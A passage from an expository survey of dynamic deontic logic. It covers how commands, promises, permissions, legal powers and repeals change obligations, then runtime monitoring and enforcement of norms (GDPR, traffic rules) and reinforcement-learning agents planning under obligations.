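
At world 1, the only link now leads to a world where agent a lacks the permission, so the command has not produced the obligation. Announcements can fail in the same way. For example, "It's raining and you don't know it" stops being true once you hear it.

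If your boss gives contradictory commands, first p and then ¬p, the first command deletes the links to worlds without p and the second deletes the remaining links. Oₐq is then true for every q, because no linked world remains in which q could fail. Axiom D therefore can't be part of this logic.

Commands from two authorities can delete all your links even when the commands don't contradict each other. In Yamada's example, your boss commands you to attend a conference in São Paulo, and your political guru commands you to join a demonstration in Tokyo on the same day. If no world in the model has you in both places, you lose all your links. Giving each authority its own set of links solves this. Your links for your boss lead to worlds where you are in São Paulo, and those for your guru lead to worlds where you are in Tokyo, so you have two obligations and can't meet both. The logic doesn't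 determine which one you should meet, which seems right unless one authority outranks the other. But if your boss changes her mind, her second command still deletes all the links in her own set, whereas in a real office it would replace the first.

### Promising and release

A promise can delete links in the same way as a command, but the speaker acquires the obligation. Yamada (2022), in *Completeness of Common sense Term-Sequnce-Deontic-Alethic Logic*, suggests this formula for a promise to keep someone safe:

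∀x∀y [Promise(x, y, Safe(y))]O(x, y, x)Safe(y)

The three places after the O are for the person who has the obligation, the person they owe it to and the person whose act created it. If Mara promises to keep her neighbour safe, she fills the first and third places and he fills the second. The second place matters because only the person in it can release her from the obligation.

If Mara's neighbour had only *asked* for the medicine, she could have said no. Yamada (2011), in *Acts of Requesting in Dynamic Logic of Knowledge and Obligation*, notes that someone making a request needs to know whether the other person will grant it. He shows that every request changes the model exactly as some more complicated command would, roughly a command to let the asker know.

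Some promises should bind only if the other side agrees. *A Formal Treatment of Contract Signature* (2020) considers someone who signs an offer that the other party never accepts. There is no contract for a court to enforce, but she may want to avoid even the appearance of a moral obligation. She can promise to keep the terms *if* the other party accepts. When promises are modeled as deleting links between worlds, this one deletes only the links to worlds where the other party accepts and she doesn't keep the terms.

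Release is harder to model, because deleting more links can't undo an earlier deletion. When Ken Satoh asked at a workshop whether authorities could change their minds in this logic, Yamada suggested keeping a record of the updates. If your boss commands you to open the window and then to shut the door, but later cancels the first command, we go back to the original links and apply only the second command.

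This gives Mara the right obligations after her release but the wrong history. Suppose she promised to ring at two and deliver by six, but she forgot to ring, and her neighbour released her at four. In the rebuilt model she never promised anything, so she did nothing wrong at two. Normally a release ends a duty from then on, and forgiving an earlier breach is a separate act.

### Commands about the future

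Yamada's logic has a related problem when read as a model of time, because a command can delete links between stages that came before it. *A Dynamic Approach to Temporal Normative Logic* (Ju and Grilletti, 2017) avoids this by using a branching tree in which some states are bad. A path is legal if none of its later states is bad. A command marks a later state as bad if no legal path through that state is one where the command is carried out.

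If someone commands Mara to deliver by six and her ride takes twenty minutes, every state in which she is still at home after twenty to six becomes bad. Classifying states this way helps her plan, since she only has to avoid the bad ones. It is less suitable for recording breaches, because it counts her as in breach almost twenty minutes before the deadline.

A command with no deadline may create no obligation. If someone tells you to make sure the table is clean some day, you can always put it off, so no state becomes bad and the path on which you never clean it remains legal. Ju and Grilletti prove that a command that doesn't itself mention bad states is guaranteed to create the obligation if and only if any failure to carry it out would show up after finitely many steps. They deliberately take the agent's point of view, and accept that an observer might say you do have an obligation.

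The agent ignores a new command if no legal path would satisfy it. This prevents contradictory commands from making everything obligatory, but it also means the earlier of two conflicting commands always takes precedence. For example, a soldier who is ordered to advance and then ordered to retreat keeps advancing.

### Ranked criteria

Van Benthem and Liu, in *Deontic Logic and Preference Change*, derive obligations from a list of criteria ranked by importance. The better of two worlds is the one that meets the first criterion on which they differ. As in Hansson's logic, something is obligatory if it holds in all the best worlds.

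Mara's evening has four possible outcomes. She delivers without ringing (A), does both (B), only rings (C) or does neither (D). Suppose her list is:

1. She delivers.
2. If she delivers, she doesn't ring.
3. If she doesn't deliver, she rings.

A and B meet the first criterion, and A beats B on the second. C beats D on the third. The ranking is therefore A, B, C, D, as in the earlier table of values, so she ought to deliver and not ring. The next table shows what happens when we change the list.

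| Change to the original list | Ranking, best first | What Mara ought to do |
|---|---|---|
| none | A, B, C, D | deliver, and not ring |
| insert "she doesn't deliver" at the top | C, D, A, B | not deliver, and ring |
| insert it just below "she delivers" | A, B, C, D | deliver, and not ring |
| remove criterion 1 | A and C, then D, then B | ring if she doesn't deliver |
| remove criteria 1 and 3 | A, C and D, then B | not do both |

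The second row could represent a new law against carrying other people's prescriptions. The law overrides her promise, but the promise stays on the list, so if parliament repeals the law that afternoon, her duty to deliver returns. In the third row, the promise outranks the law, so the law doesn't change her duty.

The fourth row is a first attempt at the release. It gets delivery right, but Mara still has to ring if she doesn't come, even though she now has nothing to explain. The modeller also has to remove the third criterion, or make it depend on her having broken a promise. Removing one norm can easily leave others in place that made sense only alongside it.

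Inserting a criterion at the top of the list has the same effect as reordering the ranking directly, by moving all the worlds that meet the criterion above all those that don't and otherwise keeping their order. Removing a criterion has no such equivalent, because different lists can produce the same ranking. Suppose Mara is also a district nurse whose job requires her to deliver the medicine. Her list then contains "she delivers" twice, once for the promise and once for the job. The ranking is the same as if she had only promised, but she still has to deliver if her neighbour releases her from the promise. Van Benthem and Liu point out more generally that repealing a law has no obvious counterpart at the level of worlds. Yamada needed a record of past commands to cancel one for the same reason, since the remaining links don't show why the others are missing.

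The ranking of criteria can be partial. If the boss's command and the guru's are both on the list and neither has priority, going to São Paulo and going to Tokyo are both better than staying at home, but neither is better than the other. The logic then implies that you ought to go to one of them. This single obligation is more useful for deciding what to do than two separate obligations you can't both meet, but it leaves out the fact that you will let somebody down.

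### Granting permission

A command determines which links to delete, but a permission doesn't determine which to add. David Lewis raised this problem in 1979. Suppose Leo is in quarantine and an official tells him he may go out. He buys bread in some of the worlds where he goes out and robs the bakery in others. Linking to all of these worlds would permit the robbery, while linking to none would leave him confined.

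Ranked criteria solve this case. If the list is "no robbery" followed by "Leo stays in", the official removes the second criterion. Leo then robs nobody in the best worlds, and he may stay in or go out. This works because the ban on going out is a separate criterion. It works less well if the only criterion is "Leo follows the lockdown rules", because removing it would lift every other restriction as well.

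Van der Meyden's 1996 logic labels steps between states, rather than states, as green (permitted) or red (forbidden). Yamada reports that Riccardo Pucella and Vicky Weissman later extended the logic so that an update can add or delete green steps. Someone still has to specify which steps an official's statement turns green.

Van der Meyden also studied free-choice permission. "You may take the bus or a taxi" normally means you may take either, but in standard deontic logic P(bus ∨ taxi) is true even if only the bus is permitted. Ju and Grilletti mention this difficulty as one reason granting permission is harder to formalise than commanding, and leave it to future work.

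Some commands seem to grant permission too. A soldier who must not fire until the captain gives the order must fire once it comes. Yamada argues that this doesn't require new links, because the ban was only on firing *without* an order, so worlds where the soldier fires on command were already acceptable. That seems right for this soldier, but in this logic a command can't permit anything that wasn't already permitted. If the ban on firing had no exceptions, the order to fire would delete all the soldier's remaining links.

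Lawyers distinguish weak permission, the absence of a ban, from strong permission, which is explicitly granted. Roy and Kulicki (2020) argue in *Legal Permissibility and Legal Competences in Hierarchical Systems with Strong Permission* that rights and freedoms are examples of strong permission, though they note that some legal theorists doubt that real legal texts contain any. The difference matters when authorities form a hierarchy. A town council may be able to ban public meetings if the constitution merely fails to ban them, but a constitutional right to meet can prevent this.

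### Who can change an obligation

To make updates like these, the speaker needs an entitlement that Hohfeld called a power. Temporal STIT logic can express a power as the ability to bring about new duties at the next stage, while Dong and Roy (2021), in *Dynamic Logic of Legal Competences*, represent its exercise as an update. They object to Lars Lindahl's older definition of the power to give someone a duty as *permission* to do so, because it confuses legal ability with legal permission.

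Dong and Roy apply their logic to a case in German contract law to show the difference between legal power and permission. Such cases are easy to construct in German law because a contract of sale obliges the seller to transfer ownership but doesn't itself transfer it. Suppose Ben contracts to sell Ana his phone, then sells it to Cem and hands it over to him. Ben still owns the phone when he hands it over, so Cem becomes its owner. Ben has the power to make this transfer, although his duty to Ana forbids it.

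The logic separates whether an act can take effect from whether it breaches an obligation. Each act has a precondition, such as the seller owning the goods, that determines whether it can take effect. For each pair of people, the logic separately ranks worlds by how well one meets their obligations to the other. Ben's transfer to Cem satisfies its precondition, so it can take effect even if the resulting world ranks low for his obligations to Ana.

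Their main example is about parking. Ivy must display a permit if she parks in a certain space, and she has parked there without one. She doesn't owe a fine until an officer with the necessary power sees the car and issues a ticket. We can model the ticket as an update that ranks worlds where Ivy pays the city above worlds where she doesn't. If a passer-by writes her a ticket, the update's precondition fails because the passer-by lacks that power, and her obligations stay the same.

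*Modelling Legal Contracts as Processes* requires that the holder of a power be able to exercise it and that the new legal relation hold after every exercise. As with Rong and Ding's second formula for legal power, the requirement that an act always have its legal effect isn't enough alone, since it is trivially true of anyone who can't perform the act.

Most powers also have time limits. If Ben's offer to Ana expires on Friday, so does her power to accept it. In *Modelling Legal Relations With Dynamic Logic*, Van Eijck and Ju (2016) call their own model of powers a "gross oversimplification" because it leaves out the flow of time.

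### Repeal, annulment and the whole code

A legislature sometimes wants to remove an obligation that isn't stated in any single provision. Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson studied this problem in "Hierarchies of Regulations and Their Logic", published in 1981 in the same collection as Thomason's paper. Lawyers call such a removal derogation. Suppose a building has three rules:

- **a.** Visitors must sign in.
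- **b.** Anyone who signs in must show identification.
- **c.** Nobody may bring a dog.

Together, a and b imply that a visitor who follows the rules will show identification. To remove this requirement while keeping as many rules as possible, the management can keep either a and c or b and c. Logic alone doesn't determine which. If a is a statute and b is only a house rule, a's higher rank is a reason to keep it. If there is no reason to prefer either option, a cautious management could keep only c, which both options include, but it would then give up both a and b when dropping one of them would be enough.

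The same problem arises for beliefs. Someone who learns that a conclusion is unsupported has to give up at least one of the premises that led to it. Alchourrón and Makinson joined Peter Gärdenfors, who had been working on belief change, and their 1985 paper became the foundation of belief revision theory. The theory usually treats a set of beliefs as including everything that follows from it. This is less suitable for a legal code, where it matters whether a requirement is a provision or only follows from other provisions. Van Benthem and Liu accordingly divide later work on norm change into approaches that edit the provisions and those that change the ranking of worlds.

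A repeal removes a legal rule from that point on, while an annulment treats it as if it had never been valid. Suppose Ivy gets her parking ticket in March. If the city repeals the permit rule in June, she still owes the fine. If a court instead annuls the rule, she owes nothing, and if she has already paid, the city should presumably refund her.

To represent an annulment, a logic needs two dates, the time a statement is about and the time from which we judge it. The statement that Ivy owes a fine in April is true when judged in April but false when judged in July, after an annulment. With a single timeline, we would have to erase the first judgment to record the second, and would lose the explanation of why she paid. Yamada's method of rebuilding the model without a cancelled command amounts to annulment, which is why it wrongly excused Mara's missed call at two.

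### Does morality change?

People can change particular moral obligations by promising, consenting or releasing someone, but nobody can abolish the moral duty to keep promises by passing a law. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart counted this immunity from deliberate change among the features that distinguish morality from law. He was discussing the morality that a society accepts, which he acknowledged can still change gradually, sometimes under the influence of legislation.

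On one view, the basic moral norms never change. New obligations arise because the facts change, as when Mara makes a promise, or because people learn more about the facts or about morality. The best argument for this view is that it explains how we can criticise the past. Slaveholders wronged the people they enslaved even where nearly everyone with power approved. If the norm against slavery had begun only when opinion changed, earlier slaveholders would have broken no moral norm by owning slaves.

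On the other view, moral norms depend at least partly on what people accept or how they live together, so they can change too. This fits many smaller duties, since what counts as an invasion of privacy or an insult differs between periods. Photography did not exist in 1700, for example, so it seems odd to suppose that people then were mistaken about the etiquette of photographing strangers.

Defenders of fixed norms can reply that a more general norm, such as "respect people's reasonable expectations", was in force all along and only the expectations changed. This is like writing "unless released" into the norm about promises. Part of the dispute is then about whether to record a change in the norms or in the circumstances, and the formal tools don't settle that part. Van Benthem and Liu observe that one can sometimes model the same scenario as either a change of preference or a change of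 information. A modeller can treat moral discovery as ruling out mistaken lists of criteria, or treat moral change as replacing one list with another, and get the same obligations afterwards.

The two models differ in what they imply about earlier conduct. If the norm changed, what people did before was permitted at the time, as with a repeal. If people discovered that they had been wrong, it was never permitted, which is closer to an annulment. Discovery is much more plausible for slavery, while change seems right for table manners or tipping. This suggests that at least some of the norms people live by change, even if the most basic ones don't.

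## Checking obligations while a machine acts

Programmers can check whether a machine is meeting its obligations as it acts by attaching a monitor, which reads events as they occur and reports whether a norm has been met, broken or neither. If the norm is a formula of linear temporal logic, the monitor can rewrite the formula after every event so that it applies only to the rest of the trace.

### Rewriting a norm event by event

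Computer scientists call this rewriting progression. Bauer and Falcone (2011), in *Decentralised LTL monitoring*, give a rule for each operator. For atomic sentences p and q, the rules amount to this:

- p becomes "true" if p holds in the current state and "false" if it doesn't.
- Xp becomes p.
- Fp becomes "true" if p holds now, and otherwise stays as it is.
- Gp becomes "false" if p fails now, and otherwise stays as it is.
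- p U q becomes "true" if q holds now, stays as it is if only p holds, and becomes "false" if neither does.

For a longer formula, the program rewrites the parts and puts the results back together.

Suppose a factory robot must notify someone within three steps of any fault. Let N₁ be "notify now", N₂ "notify now or at the next step", and N₃ "notify now or at one of the next two steps". In symbols, N₂ is notify ∨ XN₁ and N₃ is notify ∨ XN₂. The norm is G(fault → XN₃).

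| Step | Event | What the rest of the trace must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | the norm |
| 2 | fault | N₃ and the norm |
| 3 | none | N₂ and the norm |
| 4 | notification | the norm |
| 5 | fault | N₃ and the norm |
| 6 | none | N₂ and the norm |
| 7 | none | N₁ and the norm |
| 8 | none | "false" |

At step 2, the fault makes the "if" part of the norm true, so the robot must satisfy XN₃, which means the rest of the trace must satisfy N₃. There is no notification at step 3, so N₃ shrinks to N₂. The notification at step 4 meets the obligation, and only the norm remains. No notification follows the second fault, and at step 8 the last chance to comply has gone. The monitor does not have to reread the log, because the current formula contains everything about the past that still matters.

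"False" always rewrites to "false", so this monitor can't report a second breach. If the robot keeps working after step 8, the programmer has to restart the monitor with the original norm, which also erases any other pending obligation. If faults occur at steps 2 and 3, the monitor is left with N₂ and N₃, which together are equivalent to N₂, so one notification at step 4 meets both obligations. That is probably acceptable for notifications, though not for fines, as the quarantine example showed.

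Progression also depends on simplifying the results. Suppose one norm requires a siren two steps after a fault, and another forbids a siren then. No continuation can satisfy both, but a program that only simplifies each state as it arrives will detect the conflict a step late. Bauer and Falcone present simplification as a way to keep formulas short. In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) show that correct verdicts depend on it too. They prove that progression always gives the right verdict on time if the program recognises every formula that is bound to be true or bound to be false. Doing this fully can be slow, so practical monitors may give late verdicts instead.

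The rules also assume that one monitor receives every event. In a car, one component may measure the speed while another detects whether a passenger has fastened the seat belt. Bauer and Falcone therefore give each component its own monitor. A monitor without data about the belt keeps a formula about the past, such as "the belt was fastened one step ago", and passes it to a monitor that can check it, rather than treating the belt as unfastened. The final verdict is the same as a central monitor's but may arrive slightly later.

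### Three verdicts

After any finite trace, a monitor of this kind gives one of three verdicts. The norm is *met* if every possible continuation satisfies the formula, *broken* if none does, and *undecided* otherwise. The first two verdicts are final.

"Possible" here means logically possible. At ten to six, Mara is already certain to be late, but a monitor for "deliver by six" still reports "undecided", because the formula doesn't include how long her ride takes. To warn her earlier, the monitor would need a model of what she can do. *ProbGuard* (2025) turns rules for self-driving cars, such as "start moving within a fixed time of the light turning green", into small monitors and combines them with a model of the car's behaviour to estimate the probability of a breach.

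Some norms, like the earlier ones about the seller's receipt and the locked door, can receive only one of the two final verdicts, and others can receive neither.

| Norm | Can it be finally met? | Can it be finally broken? |
|---|---|---|
| Notify someone within the next three steps | yes | yes |
| Give a receipt eventually | yes | no |
| Always keep the door locked | no | yes |
| Follow every request with a grant eventually | no | no |

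The robot's standing norm belongs in the third row. Each obligation it produces can be met, but there may always be another fault.

The obligation in the last row is hard to monitor. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) explains that a later request could go unanswered after any number of grants, and a grant could still follow any waiting request. With a time limit, such as five time units for each grant, a monitor can detect every breach, provided that time keeps moving.

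They also give a test that doesn't require thinking about traces. It applies to norms written with "until", "and" and "not", where F counts as a form of "until". A monitor can detect every breach if each "until" without a time limit is inside an odd number of negations, and every case in which the norm is met if each is inside an even number. The norm about requests is ¬F(request ∧ ¬F grant). Its first F is inside one negation and its second is inside two, so it meets neither condition. With the time limit, the second F no longer counts and the norm meets the first condition.

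Researchers define "monitorable" differently, however. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2018) counts a formula as monitorable if no trace reaches a point after which a final verdict is impossible. The norm "follow every request with a grant eventually, and never sound the alarm" is monitorable by this standard, because the robot could always sound the alarm and break it. But a monitor would never detect an unanswered request, so the norm fails the stricter standard that Amara and colleagues use. The stricter standard is better for anyone relying on a monitor to find breaches.

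### Changing the norm while the monitor runs

Laws can change while a machine is running. In *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors*, Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider (2026) study when a monitor can switch to a new norm using only the information it has stored. Their example is a public registry that must notify users of certain administrative actions within 30 days, until a new law shortens the deadline to 15. The monitor already records how long each unreported action has been waiting, so it can apply the new deadline at once.

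The reverse change, from a shorter deadline to a longer one, can fail. After 15 days, a monitor that stores as little as possible for the shorter deadline needs to record only that a notice is late. If the law then allows 30 days, that record won't show whether the registry has been waiting for 20 days or 40. In the extreme case, nobody can break the original norm, so its monitor needs to store nothing.

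In this work, a switch succeeds if all later verdicts are the same as if the new norm had been in force from the start. So if the registry acted 20 days before the deadline was shortened, its notice becomes overdue as soon as the change takes effect, although the registry was within the law the day before. Legislators often protect people in this position with transitional rules, which the modeller would have to write into the new norm.

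### The dispute over temporal logic

Monitors of this kind are useful for law only if temporal formulas can express legal norms. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, doubts that they can. His example is a fictional privacy act based on Australian law:

1. Collecting personal information is forbidden, unless a court order authorises it.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
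3. Collecting medical information is forbidden, unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

Under the act's definitions, personal and medical information don't overlap. A company without a court order collects both, then destroys the personal information without reading it. Destroying it excuses its collection, but the company was still never *permitted* to collect it, so collecting the medical information was illegal. Governatori consulted about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and they all agreed.

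In his formulas, A is collecting personal information, B is destroying it, C is having a court order, and D is collecting medical information. He writes "A is forbidden" as G¬A, meaning that A never happens. As in standard deontic logic, he treats permission as the absence of a prohibition, and ¬G¬A is equivalent to FA, so he writes "A is permitted" as FA. The act becomes:

- N1: ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B)
- N2: C → FA
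- N3: G¬A → G¬D
- N4: FA → FD

The symbol ⊗ expresses compensation. ¬A ⊗ B is true if A never happens, or if A happens and B happens then or later.

In the company's trace, A and D happen together, B happens at the next moment, and C is never true. N1 is true because the destruction compensates for the collection. N2 is true because there is no court order. N3 is true because the company does collect personal information, which makes the "if" part false. N4 is true because both kinds of collection happen. The company therefore counts as compliant under these formulas, which is the wrong verdict.

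Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the translation is at fault, because "permitted" doesn't mean "will eventually happen". N2 makes it a breach to get a court order and not use it, and N4 makes it a breach to collect personal information without also collecting medical information. They instead describe three classes of trace:

- Fully compliant: G(C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D))
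- Weakly compliant: F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → FB) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D)
- Violating: F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬FB)))

In the weakly compliant traces, someone collects personal information illegally but always destroys it later, and never collects medical information without a court order. Every trace belongs to exactly one class. The company's trace is violating because D happens while C is false.

The two sides disagree about what it takes to express a norm. Alechina and colleagues require a formula to separate the traces that comply from those that don't. Governatori wants formulas that follow the structure of the act, so that the logic can be used to derive what is permitted. He concedes that his example defeats only one way of using temporal logic, and that someone could work backwards from the lawful traces to suitable formulas. He considers this useless, because a person would first have to work out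 which norms apply and when.

Alechina and colleagues are right about what a monitor needs, since it only has to classify traces. Governatori's formulas already misrepresent prohibition, before permission is involved. They express "A is forbidden" as G¬A, which means that A won't happen, not that it shouldn't. He insists that people can break a prohibition without contradiction, but in N3 the first illegal collection of medical information makes "A is forbidden" false and so lifts the ban.

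He has a point about keeping the formulas up to date. Section 3 of the act refers to permission, but the reply's formulas refer to court orders because they are the only source of permission. If parliament also allows collection with a patient's consent, section 3 can stay the same, but all three formulas have to change. One solution is to add an atomic sentence m, "collecting personal information is permitted", and write G(m ↔ C) and G(D → m). The new law then changes only the first formula, to G(m ↔ (C ∨ consent)). If there are many exceptions and priorities, it would be easier to derive m in a defeasible deontic logic and have the monitor check the result.

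The reply also has a practical weakness because it sets no deadline for destroying the data. A company therefore never receives the verdict "broken" for keeping illegally collected personal information forever. Alechina and colleagues note that a real law would probably set a time limit. They also suggest ¬Read U Destroyed, which would at least let a monitor detect anyone who reads the data before it is destroyed.

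### Preventing a breach

When the robot's monitor reports a breach at step 8, it is too late to notify anyone in time. A program that prevents breaches has to be able to intervene. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024), in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, call such a program an enforcer. What it can prevent depends on three properties that an event may have:

- *observable*: the system reports the event to the enforcer
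- *suppressable*: the enforcer can stop the event from happening
- *causable*: the enforcer can make the event happen

To enforce a prohibition, the enforcer generally needs to suppress the forbidden action. To enforce the robot's norm, it needs to observe faults and cause notifications. It can wait until the third step for the robot to send the notification, then send one itself if the robot has not. It also needs a clock, because it has to act even when no other event occurs.

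A norm may be easy to monitor but impossible to enforce. A monitor can report that a pedestrian has stepped into the road against a red light, but a car's software can't stop the pedestrian. Conversely, no monitor can give a final verdict on "follow every request with a grant eventually", but an enforcer that can cause grants can satisfy the norm by granting every request immediately. However, it can't intervene only when necessary, because granting a request now rather than a moment later is never strictly necessary. Hublet and colleagues call a norm *transparently* enforceable if an enforcer can guarantee compliance without intervening unnecessarily.

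Their introductory example requires a person's consent before any use of that person's data. An enforcer can ensure this if the system asks it for approval before each use. But the formula only requires that the person consented at some point in the past. Like the condition "Mara promised", it must also require that the person *has not withdrawn consent since*.

### Turning the GDPR into formulas

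That study mainly concerns DAPRECO, a collection of formulas that its creators say covers most of the GDPR. Hublet and colleagues converted 966 of these formulas from a variant of input/output logic into metric first-order temporal logic, which can express time limits and refer to particular people and data items.

A converted formula isn't necessarily correct or enforceable, as Article 7(1) shows. The article requires the controller, the organisation responsible for the data, to be able to prove that a person consented when processing is based on consent. DAPRECO's version, which legal experts had helped to validate, imposed this duty only if the person consented at the same moment as the processing. It would not have covered processing on Tuesday based on consent given on Monday. Hublet and colleagues changed the condition to consent at any time up to the present. They also redefined several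 terms, including one that linked processing to a purpose, whereas the article links it to consent.

They then assumed that an enforcer could suppress data processing and observe everything else the formula mentions, such as consents and the controller's ability to prove them. Under these assumptions, they confirmed with an automatic tool that the article is transparently enforceable. The enforcer has to block processing exactly when the controller can't prove consent. It can't supply the missing proof. It also has to rely on the system's reports, so an application could escape the rule by reporting that its processing isn't based on consent.

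The study examined provisions in Articles 5, 6, 7, 11, 12, 13 and 17 in a similar way. It reports unclear terms, mistakes about time and unused variables, but not how many provisions were enforceable. Hublet had already worked on enforcing a core of GDPR rules in web applications, so the approach isn't purely theoretical.

No legal experts took part, and the corrected formula for Article 7(1) still seems to contain a mistake. It distinguishes the controller from the processor, a company that handles data on the controller's behalf, and requires the person to have consented to use by the processor. But a patient normally consents to use by the hospital (the controller), not by the contractor that runs its database (the processor). Under the formula, such consent would not trigger the hospital's duty to prove it. The tool can't catch this mistake because it checks whether a formula is enforceable,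 not whether it matches the law.

### Traffic rules

Traffic law raises the same problems for physical machines. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll wrote traffic rules for dual carriageways in linear temporal logic and evaluated them on a public dataset (*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, 2020). The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) reports that other researchers have formalised German interstate rules on safe distances and overtaking.

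Some temporal logics can measure by how much a car meets or misses a requirement, as well as whether it complies. If the law requires a gap of 30 metres, a car with a gap of 32 metres has a margin of 2 metres, and one with a gap of 25 metres falls short by 5 metres. A car that tracks its margin can brake when the margin shrinks, before it breaks the rule. Rules can also conflict, as when a driver has to cross a line to avoid an obstacle, so some systems rank them by importance.

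Writing such rules by hand takes experts a lot of work, and they have to revise the rules whenever the law changes. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore use a language model to derive driving requirements from the text of the law. They divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and trained the model to match each provision to the situations where it applies, using 227 categories such as "T-intersection".

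| Method | Share of applicable categories found | Share of chosen categories that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 95.6% | 19.3% |
| The same model after training on the categories | 95.3% | 76.3% |

The untrained model found nearly all the applicable categories, but about four in five of its choices were wrong. For example, it often gave the label "intersection" to provisions that only mentioned traffic lights. Training removed most of these errors, but about a quarter of the model's choices were still wrong. A car that relied on these labels could follow rules that don't apply and, for example, slow down for no reason, which can be dangerous.

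Jian and colleagues then tested the requirements that the system derived for 5,897 recorded traffic scenarios. They split the scenarios into 104,608 segments containing 896 different combinations of conditions, and wrote the correct requirements for each combination by hand. They report that their method improved accuracy by 36.9% for things a car must do and 38.2% for things it must not do.

These figures measure how closely the system's wording and meaning match the handwritten text, not whether any car obeyed the law. Such scores can miss important mistakes. "Don't overtake if the car ahead is signalling left" differs by one word from the same rule with "right", but a car that followed the wrong one could hit a vehicle as it turned. Jian and colleagues also used the system as an onboard monitor in field tests. For this, it has to connect each requirement to something the car can detect.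 "Slow down in a work zone", for instance, needs a speed limit and a reliable way to recognise where the zone begins and ends.

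## Machines that plan and learn under changing obligations

An enforcer can stop a delivery drone at the edge of a playground, but it doesn't give the drone a route around the playground. To plan such a route, the drone has to take the obligation into account when it chooses its actions.

Computer scientists usually model these choices as a Markov decision process. The model lists the possible states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward, a number the agent receives at each step. The value of a policy is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards discounted. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 one step later and 8.1 two steps later. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns a policy by trial and error, usually without knowing the probabilities or rewards in advance. In the most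 common version, it estimates the value of each action in each state, corrects the estimates as rewards arrive, and comes to prefer the actions with the highest estimates.

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Obligations often depend on the past, for example on whether Mara has made a promise, so the state has to include a record of any past events that still affect them.

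### Obligations defined by the best policy

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, derive an agent's obligations from the values of its actions. Their logic, Expected Act Utilitarianism, unrolls a decision process into a STIT tree in which each visit to a state becomes a moment and each history's value is its total discounted reward. An agent ought to see to it that p if every action with the highest expected value guarantees p. A gambler facing poor odds therefore ought to refrain, an obligation that doesn't follow from Horty's dominance rule. The 2024 paper adds a version for whole policies, in which the agent ought to see to it that p if p holds on every history that an optimal policy allows.

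Here p can include a probability. In the paper's main example, a drone carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high wind. Each move succeeds only 70% of the time, and otherwise the drone slips in another direction. No policy can guarantee that it avoids a playground on the way, so the designers require it to do so with probability at least 0.75.

To check whether an agent has an obligation, the algorithm computes an optimal policy, deletes every action that this policy doesn't choose, and tests whether p holds in what remains. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried this on a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and over three million transitions. The obligation checks for which they report times took 21 to 25 seconds each. If several policies are equally good, the algorithm checks only one of them, so it can report an obligation that the definition doesn't support.

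### Repairing a policy

The drone earns 10 points for each step at the hospital and loses 1 point for each step elsewhere. The highest-value policy almost never avoids the playground. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas compare three ways to repair this policy without changing the reward.

| Method | How it works | Chance of avoiding the playground | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | | near 0 | 142 |
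| Line search | tries mixtures of the best policy and the one most likely to avoid the playground | near 1 | about 110 |
| Average gradient | makes small changes that balance value and avoidance | almost 1 | just under 110 |
| Alternating gradient | improves avoidance when it is below 0.75, and value otherwise | about 0.75 | almost 120 |

The third method keeps the most value because it permits any risk up to the threshold. The designers tolerated a 25% risk because of the wind, and the repaired drone accepts nearly all of that risk to save time, even though other policies would almost always avoid the playground. The threshold therefore needs to be close to the lowest risk that people can reasonably demand, not just a risk they could tolerate.

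The drone's memory also limits what it can do. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas consider letting it fly over the playground if it has stopped at a checkpoint for a safety inspection. The policy that sends the drone to the checkpoint is worth less than 40. Its choices depend only on the drone's position, so it can't switch to the faster route after the inspection. Adding "has passed inspection" to the state would allow it to switch.

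In another experiment, the agent explored 24 random grids where it was obliged to avoid coins that carried a reward. A shield, a kind of enforcer, blocked any action that would break the obligation. Shielded agents that learned only from the reward didn't learn to avoid the coins. Without the shield, their policies would have met the obligation less than 20% of the time on average. An agent trained with an enforcer may therefore need one permanently, unless its training also takes the obligation into account.

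### Maximising reward within a constraint

In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) look for the most rewarding policy among those that meet an obligation. Their algorithm starts with a policy that meets the obligation and goes through the states one at a time. In each state, it considers only actions that leave a high enough probability of success, and switches to one if that increases the value. It stops when no single switch helps.

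The result is a local optimum, meaning that a better policy may exist, but reaching it would require changing the policy in several states at once. The algorithm found the best policy in a four-state model. In a six-state model, where a robot had to reach a target with a probability of at least 0.3, it stopped at a policy worth 26.03, while the best was worth 78.71. The starting policy differed from the best one in only one state, but the algorithm came to a different state first, accepted a smaller improvement there, and never made the needed change.

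Occasional random switches help the algorithm escape. On a harder task in the same six-state model, the most successful setting found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs. Makarova and Abbas could count these successes because the models were small enough for them to try every policy. A designer with a realistic model couldn't try them all, so wouldn't know how much value the agent was losing.

More seriously, the algorithm as printed can break the obligation it is supposed to preserve. Suppose a robot must deliver a parcel with a probability of at least 0.3. It has a 0.5 chance of getting through a gate, and the delivery fails if it doesn't. Beyond the gate, a careful route always succeeds, while a more rewarding route succeeds with probability 0.3. With the careful route, the overall chance of delivery is 0.5. Once the robot is past the gate, the algorithm accepts the more rewarding route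 because its chance of success from there is 0.3, but this lowers the chance from the start to 0.15. The proof that every step preserves the obligation does not account for this. Checking the probability from the start after each switch would fix the problem.

### Can values determine obligations?

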